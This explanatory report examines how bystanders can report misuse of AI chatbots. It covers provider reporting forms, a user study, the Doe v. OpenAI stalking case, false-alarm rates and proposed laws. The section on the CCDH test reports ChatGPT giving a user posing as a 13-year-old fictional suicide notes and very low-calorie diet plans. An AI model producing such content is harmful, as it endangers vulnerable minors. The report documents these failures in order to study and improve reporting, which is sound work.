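OpenAI has a separate reporting procedure for almost every part of ChatGPT. Someone with a conversation open can tap the thumbs-down icon under an answer and choose "Safety or Legal concern". There are other buttons for shared conversations, adverts and the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, someone who is sent a link to a conversation, such as a classmate, can report it without signing in.

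These buttons only help someone who can see the content. If someone finds her brother's chat on a shared laptop, she can tap the thumbs-down icon, but the report would come from his account and might look like his own complaint about the answer. A father who has only heard about a chat can't use the buttons to report it.

He could use the web form, OpenAI's *Report Content*, which is more flexible. It covers breaches of OpenAI's policies as well as illegal content. OpenAI asks for web addresses "where available", so people can apparently send a report without a link. The form also refers to "content or activity", which could include what someone is doing. But OpenAI asks anyone who thinks the material is illegal to explain why in detail and, if possible, to name the law. It warns that it may not be able to act without enough information.

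To act on a private conversation, OpenAI would also need a way to find the account, most likely an email address. A relative usually knows an address for the user, though the user may have signed up with a different one. The target of a scam call will rarely know any address for the caller. OpenAI keeps the report confidential, but if it acts on a violation, it tells the owner of the content what it did. A user who has confided in only one person could then guess who reported him.

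OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs people in the EU to a form for reporting illegal content, and lists a support chatbot and a telephone number for other questions. Many of the adults Eisenman and colleagues interviewed would have preferred to report by phone, but OpenAI's number is a general contact line, not a service for urgent threats. A notice under the act must include a reasoned explanation, the sender's identity, a statement of good faith and a web address, but a private chat has no public web address.

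According to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, members of the public can report content that another user shares publicly or that they receive from Claude, using a report button on shared conversations or an online form. Anthropic also takes reports of safety issues by email, but asks for enough detail to let its staff replicate the problem. That requirement makes sense for a flaw in the model but not for a colleague's threat, which nobody can replicate. After a warning, Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones.

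The French company Mistral has a form for reporting content that is illegal, harmful or against its policies. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* says that anyone who submits the form gives the company the right to access the reported content, including "your input and output". This wording implies that the person reporting was using the chatbot.

None of these routes is specifically for reporting another user's private conduct. Staff may still accept such a report, as OpenAI's support team appears to have done in the stalking case, but a worried relative would have little reason to expect them to.

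### Can AI help people write a better report?

Most people can describe a threat but can't say which law it breaks. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could help people identify the relevant law when they file a Digital Services Act notice. Their results cover 450 people in Germany, who each saw a mock social media feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law. Participants had to report the illegal posts, choose the right legal category and explain their reasons.

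The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, and the results include 150 people from each. The first group had no help. The second had an assistant that suggested a single category with a short justification. The third had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several categories, with none selected in advance. The researchers made the advice in both assisted groups correct for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

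| Assistant | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 87% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw only one suggestion chose the right category less than half the time. They were most often misled when the wrong category was close to the right one, such as incitement instead of hate speech. Decisions took longer with the arguments, typically 236 seconds compared with 204 for a single suggestion. When the advice was right, people who saw a single suggestion did five points better, but that difference could be due to chance.

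Taking the figures at face value, the better design depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, then people choose correctly at these rates:

single suggestion: 0.867*p* + 0.46(1 − *p*)

arguments for and against: 0.82*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.86, so a single suggestion produces more accurate reports only if the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. This assumes its mistakes are similar to those in the experiment.

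Neither assistant improved people's written explanations compared with having no help. This may be the more important result for AI misuse, because a company's staff can decide for themselves whether a threat counts as harassment or incitement, but they can't learn what the threatened woman knows unless she tells them. The experiment concerned public posts, so it can't show whether an assistant would help a mother describe her son's chats. It also can't show whether an assistant would encourage people to report harmless material, because the researchers excluded participants who had done so.

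### A test of OpenAI's form

In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, describes a test it ran. In September 2025, its researchers opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders, sometimes telling the chatbot that the material was for a presentation. The answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets.

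The next day, the researchers picked out the 20 most harmful answers and reported each one separately through OpenAI's web form. They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days. The reply didn't identify which of the 20 reports it was about or offer any next step.

This is poor service, especially for a child who might have been in danger. OpenAI's form now says people should receive confirmation that their report has arrived. But staff could have read all 20 reports without replying to each one, or treated them as one complaint because they came from the same account on the same day. Those shared details also make the test closer to a single trial than to 20, so the one-in-20 figure can't be used as OpenAI's general response rate.

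The reports also concerned the chatbot's answers rather than another user's behavior. A company might have the people who train the model handle complaints about its answers, and have investigators handle reports about a dangerous user. The test shows that someone who uses the form may never learn what happened to a report, but it can't show how OpenAI would treat a warning about a planned attack.

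### Doe v. OpenAI

The most detailed public account of a report about a person comes from a woman who sued OpenAI, under the name Jane Doe, over her ex-boyfriend's stalking. Nearly all of it is her side's version, set out in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers filed in San Francisco on 9 April, and in a request for an emergency order the next day.

Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became convinced after months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. After she ended the relationship, he used the chatbot to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

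On 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him that it was deactivating his account for activity in the category "Mass Casualty Weapons". Doe says that an automated system had flagged it. He appealed, and later that day OpenAI wrote that it had carefully reviewed the account and was upholding the decision. The next day it said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologized, and restored it. Doe says a human reviewer made the decision to restore it. She knows about the messages because he blind-copied her on his emails with the company.

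Over the next few days he demanded compensation from OpenAI's Trust and Safety Team and sent it a link to a report that gave Doe's full name. According to the complaint, the team replied as if his message were about a login problem.

On 13 November, Doe emailed the same team and OpenAI's support address. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied from the support address the next day, in an email signed with only a first name. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more.

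His messages then became more threatening. At the end of December, he left a voicemail warning that she had little time to walk away "with your legs intact". On 6 January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him later that month, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him into a mental-health facility. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the court dismissed the charges on 8 April because the state had taken too long to transfer him there from jail.

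Some of the allegations are weaker than they first appear. Doe's lawyers write that when the reviewer restored the account in August, it contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But they know those titles from a screenshot that the user sent Doe around 25 September, almost four weeks later. Elsewhere in the complaint, they treat the same chats as evidence that he was getting worse after the account was restored. The chats may not have existed when the reviewer examined the account.

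The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnoea suffocates her unborn child. A list of files that the man sent OpenAI supports this reading, since one was about that subject and another claimed 400 million such suffocations a night. Similar writing might also have triggered the weapons flag, which would help explain why a reviewer thought it was a mistake, but only the chats could confirm this.

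The November report is stronger evidence against OpenAI. As the complaint quotes it, Doe's email described harassment and delusions but no threat of violence, so it might not have met the company's standard for telling the police. Closing an account requires much less, and OpenAI's rules prohibited harassment. Doe had given the company enough information to find the account and check whether he was using it to write the reports. Its records should also have included the weapons flag from August. Even if that flag was wrong, a second warning from an unconnected source was a good reason to review the account again. Someone at OpenAI may have done so and decided against a ban, but if so, nobody told Doe.

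If her account is accurate, the case counts as independent detection by both a system and a person, although the flag and the report were about different kinds of misuse. Doe learned of the misuse, took it seriously and told the company that could stop it, which is all a bystander can do. The failure was in the response to her report, as it was in many of the mass shootings where somebody had made a report.

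### OpenAI's response and the court order

OpenAI says it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe's lawyers had contacted the company that day, but its claim that it was first informed then is hard to reconcile with the reply she says she received in November. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company was reviewing the lawsuit and had improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of mental distress.

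Doe asked the court to make OpenAI keep the man off its services, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and any other potential victims about threats in his chats, and give her the chat logs. OpenAI agreed only to suspend his accounts and take steps to stop him from opening new ones.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers copies of the man's chats by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had objected that barring someone from using ChatGPT for any purpose could violate his right to free speech. Volokh agreed that the order raised serious concerns, partly because the man had no chance to be heard. He added that OpenAI could choose to cut off a user without raising the same constitutional problem. A company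 is therefore freer to act on a bystander's report than a court is to order it to act.

The April order appears to be the latest reported ruling in the case, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. Similar litigation could take years. In July, lawyers told a San Francisco judge that lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT led people to harm themselves could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

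Doe's report could matter a good deal in court. In a separate lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about Doe's stalker, because Doe had sent the company his name and email address.

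### What the company and the bystander each know

Doe and OpenAI each had information that the other lacked:

| Information | Doe | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The text of his chats | Only what he sent her | Yes |
| Whether the chats named other targets | No | Yes |
| Who had received the fake reports | Yes, at least in part | Only if he mentioned it or someone told the company |
| His voicemails and texts | Yes | Only if he mentioned them or someone told the company |
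| How his behaviour had changed since she met him | Yes | Only as it appeared in his chats and emails |
| The weapons flag | Yes, because he blind-copied her | Yes |

The third row may matter most. A reviewer who sees a strange psychological profile of an ex-girlfriend could take it for a man's private attempt to get over a breakup. Once she reports that her managers and clients have received it, it is plainly harassment. OpenAI acknowledges that its software may miss a user's intent, which someone who knows the user can often explain. That person may know, for instance, that the "character" in the user's story is his sister.

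A bystander can also link accounts that look unrelated to the company. A banned user may return with a new email address, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly did. A friend who gets messages from both addresses knows they belong to the same person, while the provider's software has to infer it.

Unlike a bystander, the company can read chats that the user never showed anyone. Doe had a screenshot with two alarming chat titles but didn't notice them at the time. OpenAI could have opened the chats and found out whether "Violence list expansion" was a list of victims, a piece of fiction or something else. A company can also check a report against the user's chats, which offers some protection to a user whose ex-partner makes up an accusation. But the chats may not confirm a true report, since a user can threaten someone without mentioning it to a chatbot.

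A bystander can currently tell the company what she knows, but she learns little or nothing about what it finds. Keeping a user's conversations private is a good default, because the person asking for them could be the stalker rather than the victim. But it meant that Doe couldn't find out whether the chats contained a plan to hurt her, or give them to the police, without going to court. After the man's release, one of her lawyers said that he had threatened her again and that OpenAI could provide information about "his location and plans", according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*.

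## What do false alarms cost, and which route produces more of them?

Software that scans everyone will usually flag more harmless people than bystanders report, because it covers far more people. The provider's reviewers determine how many of those false alarms reach the police, and no AI provider appears to have published its reviewers' error rate. A person wrongly reported can face anything from an awkward talk with a school counsellor to a night in jail.

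### Why most alarms are false

Planned violence is so rare that even an accurate test for it will mostly flag harmless people. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Two examples with invented numbers show how it affects each route.

Suppose a provider scans a million users, ten of whom are planning violence. Its software flags 90% of the planners (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate):

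0.9 × 10 = 9 true flags

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false flags

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is about a real planner.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the same people alarm someone they know, and that eight of the ten planners are among them. Bystanders report half of those eight and 5% of the other 1,992:

0.5 × 8 = 4 true reports

0.05 × 1,992 ≈ 100 false reports

About one report in 26 is correct, so a report is roughly four times as likely to be correct as a flag from the software. But bystanders are much worse than the software at telling planners from harmless people. They are ten times as likely to report a planner as anyone else they consider, while the software is 900 times as likely to flag a planner as anyone else it scans. Reports are more often correct only because one in 250 of the people bystanders consider is a planner, compared with one in 100,000 of the people the software scans.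 If bystanders judged all million users with the same accuracy, they would report five planners and 50,000 harmless people.

Bystanders also miss six of the ten planners, while the software misses one. Four of those six alarm bystanders who don't report them, and the other two never alarm anyone.

A provider can review flags before it refers anyone to the police, though. If its reviewers dismissed 95% of the false flags and kept eight of the nine true ones, the company would refer 58 people, 50 of them harmless. A school team would also screen the bystanders' 104 reports, so a fair comparison has to count both routes' false alarms at the same stage.

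### How often real systems are wrong

In the first half of 2026, banned users sent Anthropic 398,000 appeals and the company overturned 42,000 bans, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans, but neither figure is an error rate. Some wrongly banned users won't have appealed, and some users who appealed had broken the rules. Reviewers can also make mistakes on appeal, as OpenAI may have done when it restored the account of Jane Doe's stalker. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons other than suspected harm, so some reversals may be unrelated to it.

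In the previous six months, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, a success rate of about 3%. That rate then more than tripled, while the number of bans rose almost eightfold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic banned more people by mistake or became more willing to overturn bans.

The evidence about school monitoring software is better, because public records requests have let reporters see how schools judged the alerts. Gaggle, the service that flagged the pupil in DeLand, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis in Lurye (2025), *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained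 the words "mental health".

Officials took about a third of the alerts seriously, far more than the 1% in the invented example. But Gaggle also looks for signs of self-harm and bullying, which are much more common than plans for an attack, so its alerts about violence alone could be wrong much more often. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which gives the district reason to accept some false alarms.

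In another district, in Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, roughly 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. The principal there called in one girl over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school in the district defended such alerts because they let her get to know students she hadn't met.

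A conversation like that is a minor burden, but the record of it can cause harm later. According to Newsday, reporters who asked for documents about the software accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student files, which anyone with the link could have opened without a password.

### What a wrong report can lead to

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message and police arrested her that morning. Her mother told Lurye that officers had strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

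The friends in the chat had seen the teasing that led to the joke, so they were better placed than the software to understand it. But a classmate's report of the same sentence could have led to the same arrest, because a new Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

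In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to hospitalise students for involuntary psychiatric care in 72 cases. Some of these students may have been in real danger, so the 72 cases were not necessarily all false alarms. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary psychiatric examination as traumatic.

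*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, acknowledges that a person startled by a police visit may react badly and the encounter can escalate. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, add that a message disclosed to prevent harm can become evidence for a prosecution, as it did for the Florida woman who used Claude as a diary. They examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral, or whether it tells the user afterwards. Someone whom a company wrongly refers may therefore never find out or get to explain.

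Malicious reports are rarer than mistaken ones, at least on school tip lines, where about 2% to 3% of reports are deliberately false. But a single malicious report can lead to a death. In 2017, a man phoned police in Wichita, Kansas, and pretended to be holding hostages at an address he had been given during a dispute between online gamers. A man who had no part in the dispute came to the door, and officers shot and killed him.

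Generative AI gives a malicious person more ways to raise a false alarm about someone. He could fake a screenshot of a chat, or type threats into an ex-partner's account and let the provider's software flag them. A provider, unlike a school, could expose the fake screenshot by checking the provider's chat records. The planted threats would be harder to expose, because they would really be in the account.

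### Who gets reported

The Los Angeles police collect reports of behaviour that might be preparation for terrorism. Members of the public started 175 of the 215 reports in 2013–14, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports, Fiscal Year 2013/2014* (2015). A specialist unit rejected 54 of the 215 as unfounded, and the inspector general thought it should have rejected six more. The true share of false alarms was probably much higher, because a report could pass if the behaviour looked like preparation for an attack and fell into one of 16 categories, such as photography.

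According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, 30% of the people identified in the reports that police passed to a regional intelligence centre were Black. Roughly one in ten of the city's residents is Black. The inspector general said he had found no evidence of racial profiling, according to LAist. His review mainly checked whether police had followed their own rules. If residents are quicker to report a Black man with a camera than a white one, Black people can be overrepresented in the reports even when police process every report correctly.

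A later review, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports 2022* (2024), covers all 45 reports from 2022 and 2023. Police rejected 16 of them. The eight people named in the rejected reports were six Hispanic men and two Black men, too few to establish a pattern. Of the 37 people whom police couldn't name, ten were men described as Middle Eastern, the largest group. The review gives no figures on religion.

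School threat assessment provides much larger numbers. In the Florida districts covered by one study, Black students made up about 21% of enrolment but 37% of those referred for an assessment, according to the National Criminal Justice Association. Comparing each group's share of referrals with its share of enrolment gives

(37 ÷ 21) ÷ (63 ÷ 79) ≈ 2.2

so a Black student was about 2.2 times as likely as another student to be referred. Disability makes a difference too. *Referral Rates for School Threat Assessment* (2025) covers 15,301 assessments in one state, and 41% of them concerned students with disabilities. Nationally, about 15% of public school students receive special education.

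These gaps don't prove that the people making referrals are biased. For example, a disability that affects self-control may lead a student to blurt out more threats. But a teacher or classmate could also misread unusual behaviour as dangerous. In Britain, about 36% of people referred to Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme, had a mental-health condition or a form of neurodiversity, most often autism, according to ASIS International. Rights & Security International's *More autistic people referred to Prevent, new Home Office statistics indicate* says the organisation's own literature review found no persuasive evidence linking autism to violence.

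Schools seem to treat students more equally once an assessment begins. *Racial/ethnic parity in disciplinary consequences using student threat assessment* (Cornell, Maeng and colleagues, 2018) found no statistically significant racial differences in discipline among 1,836 students in Virginia. *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Equity in Exclusionary School Discipline* (2025), a study of about 19,000 Florida students, found that Black and Hispanic students had slightly higher suspension rates than white students but similar expulsion rates. Equal treatment during assessment doesn't correct for unequal referral. If schools suspend a fifth of the students they assess in every group, a group referred at twice the rate will still be suspended at twice the rate.

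### The case against wider reporting, and the replies

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab objects to a legal duty to report on civil-liberties grounds. He argues that it would push AI companies to pass on anything ambiguous, and that people would stop using chatbots to think through difficult feelings. Companies also lack the context that threat assessment needs, such as a user's psychiatric history or access to weapons. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Michael Geist, also a Canadian law professor, calls for more openness from the companies instead of more reports to the police.

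Diab's point about context is weaker against bystander reporting, since a relative may know about the hospital stay or the gun. His point about trust may be stronger, because people could become wary of confiding in friends as well as in software. He does not measure either effect.

A common reply is that trained staff can screen reports before anyone calls the police. Diab accepts that a triage body would reduce over-reporting by companies, but objects that it would still depend on software scanning private conversations. That objection doesn't apply to reports where a person, rather than software, first noticed the problem.

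Since January 2020, Los Angeles police officers have had to consult the specialist unit before filing a report. Police rejected 53% of reports in the five years before the change and 39% in the four years after it. But the number they accepted also fell, from about 71 a year to 16, and the total number of reports had been falling since 2015. The lower rejection rate is consistent with better screening, but these figures can't establish that screening caused it or rule out that screening also discarded useful reports.

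Britain screens far more cases through Prevent, its anti-terror programme. Specialist police officers assess each referral and decide whether to send it to a panel that can offer support, according to the Home Office (2026). Rights & Security International reports that, of 10,293 referrals in the latest figures, the authorities closed 79% without further action or sent them to other services. Those 79% weren't all false alarms. The teenager who killed three children in Southport in July 2024 had been referred three times but had not met the threshold because there was no evidence of a fixed ideology, according to BBC News' *Record referrals to Prevent anti-terror programme*. Stricter screening protects more people who are harmless, but it can also miss someone who is dangerous.

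Another reply is that schools and police should offer support before punishment. This has the best evidence, since the randomised trial in 40 Virginia schools found that threat assessment led to more counselling and fewer long suspensions. Ordinary practice can be harsher. Across Virginia, schools disciplined students in 71% of cases and referred 32% for school counselling, according to figures in K-12 Dive. The advocacy group Texas Appleseed (2023) reports that Texas districts often carry out incomplete assessments, which mostly end in exclusion or a police referral. The trial is therefore good evidence for the programme it tested, but not for every school team that calls its work threat assessment.

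*Between 988 and 911*, from the Social Science Research Council, describes a similar proposal for AI users. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats to the police, and 988, the American crisis line, could support some of the other users. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Penalties for knowingly false reports have the least evidence behind them. The Wichita caller received a 20-year prison sentence, but one case can't show whether such penalties deter others. They could also discourage honest people from reporting, some of whom already fear that the police will suspect them if they come forward. Limiting the offence to reports that the sender knew were false should reduce that risk, though a frightened student may not know that honest mistakes are exempt.

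## How should a channel for reporting AI misuse be designed?

A worried friend or relative should probably report to an existing tip line or the police, because those services can reach the person suspected of misuse. The services should have a quick way to get information from the AI company. This is a judgement based on school tip lines, fraud hotlines and the failures of AI companies' current reporting forms, since nobody appears to have tested a channel built for reporting AI misuse.

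### Three possible arrangements

Each provider could run its own channel, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. Existing school, workplace and police tip lines could also take reports of AI misuse. Or a central body could take every report and pass it to whoever can act, as NCMEC does with child abuse material in the United States.

| | Provider's own channel | Existing tip lines | Central body |
|---|---|---|---|
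| Who can identify the user | The provider, if the report includes an email address or a link | The bystander and local staff, who often know the person's name | Staff, if the bystander gives a name or the provider helps |
| Who can reach the person | Only the police, once the provider calls them | School staff, managers or local police | Whichever local agency gets the report |
| Who can act at night | Reviewers on shift can close an account | Police can visit, though school staff may be asleep | Staff on shift can call local police |
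| What happens with an open-weight model | The provider has no account to look up | The report works as usual if someone knows the person | Staff can pass on the report, but no company has the chats |

A provider's staff can read the conversation but know much less about the person who wrote it. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that judging a threat requires finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to carry it out, according to The Star. A roommate or brother can often answer all three questions.

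Tip lines, by contrast, can send someone to a user's home but can't read the user's chats. The police can sometimes obtain them. American law lets communications providers voluntarily give a customer's messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Cheon and colleagues used this law as a benchmark for AI companies but didn't settle whether it applies to chatbots. Police already make a few emergency requests to OpenAI.

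A central clearinghouse for threats would spare bystanders from working out which company or police force to contact, but it would lack two advantages that NCMEC has. Federal law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and hash matching can recognise a known image. No software can match a sentence against a list of real threats. NCMEC's system still produced poor-quality reports and overloaded police, according to research that Cheon and colleagues cite.

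The most promising arrangement therefore combines local tip lines that take reports, staff on call at each provider to answer them, and a national service that routes reports only for people who have no local tip line, such as an adult worried about a neighbour.

### Design choices

Anyone should be able to report misuse, with or without an account on the AI service. Most of Safe2Tell's reports come from bystanders, and many of the tips that expose workplace fraud come from customers and vendors. A form open only to users would exclude many of the people most likely to notice misuse.

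Confidentiality is a better default than anonymity. Most participants in the Canadian interviews preferred confidentiality, and few of Safe2Tell's anonymous tipsters stay logged in to answer questions. A channel should still offer anonymity, because some people fear retaliation and will report only if nobody can learn their name.

The form should ask for facts that a bystander is likely to have:

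- who the person is and where they are now
- what the bystander saw or heard, and when
- who might be in danger
- whether the person has a weapon or has made other preparations
- which AI service they used and under what email address, if the bystander knows
- how to contact the bystander safely

The chatbot that Falduti and Radu built for victims of image abuse asks for the victim's location so it can give the right police number. A police officer who tried it thought even its brief draft was enough to start a case. A reporting form shouldn't ask which law the misuse broke, and it should tell people not to copy sexual images of anyone under 18.

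Staff need a rule for picking out urgent reports. Cheon and colleagues propose one for companies' own referrals to the police. The harm must be serious, and normally it should also be imminent and have an identifiable target. They would drop the last two conditions where a person has made concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a human reviewer has confirmed that the intent is real and the attack possible. The same rule seems sensible for bystanders' reports, though Cheon and colleagues did not study tips from other people. The Tumbler Ridge attack is a reason to accept the exception, since OpenAI found no imminent plan eight months beforehand. The exception would also produce more false alarms. Anyone who thinks an attack is about to happen should see the emergency number before the form.

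A report should go to someone local with the power to act, and one named person should be responsible for it. At Lancaster Country Day, the school and the state both had the tip, but the police began investigating only after parents called them. Someone also has to decide whether to warn the target. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts the case behind American therapists' duty to protect others. A patient told clinicians at a University of California hospital that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted campus police, who released him because he seemed rational and promised to avoid her. He later killed her, and her parents sued, arguing that someone should have warned her or confined him.

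Reports about self-harm alone should usually go to a crisis service. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies do this because fear of forced treatment can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. Some people drawn to violence may one day get similar support. ThroughLine, a startup that directs at-risk users of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to crisis services, is exploring whether to cover violent extremism too, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

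The bystander should hear that the report has arrived, who has it and what to do if things get worse. Later, staff should say whether they acted, without giving details. There is no good evidence that feedback leads people to report more, but most of the Canadian participants wanted it. Jane Doe would also have learned from it that she needed to go elsewhere.

How long to keep reports is almost entirely a matter of judgement. Deleting them quickly protects people who did nothing wrong, for example from leaks like the accidental release of student files to reporters. But a second warning is more informative when staff can still find the first. A reasonable compromise is to delete reports within weeks once staff have shown them to be false, and to keep unresolved ones for a year.

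The reported person should learn about the report once any danger has passed, and should be able to request a review by someone who had no part in the decision. None of the AI companies that Cheon and colleagues studied promises to tell users about a referral. American health privacy rules offer a weaker version of this protection, letting patients request a list of certain disclosures of their records. Telling the person can expose the bystander, especially when only one friend saw the chat. Staff should therefore describe the concern without quoting the report, and may sometimes have to say nothing.

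### A roommate's report

Suppose Priya, a university student, borrows her roommate Dana's laptop at 11 p.m. on a Friday. She finds an open chatbot conversation about how to attack Leo, another student, after his Monday class. She reads a few lines, notices Dana's email address in the corner of the screen and closes the laptop.

If Priya reports to the provider, she first has to find the right form. Her report could stall there, because the form may ask for a link and a private chat doesn't have one. If she adds Dana's email address, a reviewer can open the conversation and see whether Dana has asked where Leo lives or is writing a crime novel. But the report may sit in a queue until Monday, or the reviewer may close the account and take no further action. Even if the provider calls the police that night, officers won't know which building to visit unless Priya has mentioned it. If Dana used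 an open-weight model, the company that made it has no conversation to check, and staff may close the report.

A tip line could get campus police to Dana's door within the hour and have another officer check on Leo. The most likely problem is that the tip line doesn't serve the university, since many school tip lines don't. If it does, the report could still stall if Priya logs off before an analyst asks her where Dana is. It could also stall at the door if Dana says it was a story, because the officers haven't seen the chat. They could make an emergency request to the provider for it, or ask the university's threat assessment team to talk to Dana, Leo and Priya in the morning. With an open-weight model, they would have to get the chat from the laptop, with Dana's consent or a warrant, but everything else would work the same way.

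A central body could contact campus police and the provider at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 70% chance of responding in time. If the police wait for the provider's answer before they visit, the chance that they arrive in time is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If both act immediately, the chance that at least one responds in time is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. This gain disappears if each assumes that the other is dealing with the report. The report could also stall before it reaches either of them if staff have a backlog or send it to the wrong town. With an open-weight model, only the call to campus police would help.

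In all three versions, Priya could also call the emergency number herself. Any channel should tell her to do so if the threat has a named target and a day.

### What new and proposed laws would change

The main proposals deal mostly with what a provider must do about its own users. They say much less about helping someone like Priya.

| Law or proposal | What the provider must do | What a bystander gets |
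|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Direct users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone to a human crisis service, and disclose any criteria for telling the police | A way for users to flag the chatbot's conduct, and a regulator that takes submissions from the public |
| California, AB 1988 | Warn users who express an intention to harm themselves or others, then pause the chat | Nothing specific |
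| Colorado's chatbot act | Have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and report on it every year | Nothing specific |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Accept notices of illegal content, and tell the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | A right to send a notice and get an answer |

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced four months after Tumbler Ridge, would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when a chatbot company should notify the RCMP. The bill's test is a reasonable suspicion that someone may kill or seriously injure another person, and it doesn't mention imminence. The bill itself wouldn't require companies to notify the police. They would have to disclose their criteria for doing so, "if any", so a company with none could apparently comply by saying it has none. The bill also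 wouldn't require companies to search conversations for harmful content.

The bill would give bystanders more help on social media than on chatbots. A social media company would have to tell a user who flags a post what action it took, though not whether it told the police. A chatbot company would only have to confirm that it received the flag. Chatbot users could flag harmful answers or the company's failure to deal with someone who expresses an intention to kill. If Priya had her own account, she might be able to report Dana's chat on the second ground, but the bill is unclear on this. Each company would also have to provide a contact person to hear users' concerns about the chatbot and the company's safety measures.

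Supporters see the bill as a first step. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, said its effect depends on how the details are worked out (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed it but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

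The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the "crises intervention services" in the bill could include the RCMP, which would expose private chats to the police. The bill requires the chatbot to direct the user to such a service, which is different from sending it the conversation. The privacy concern is stronger for companies' own referrals, because public guidelines could push cautious companies to report more. The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists free expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

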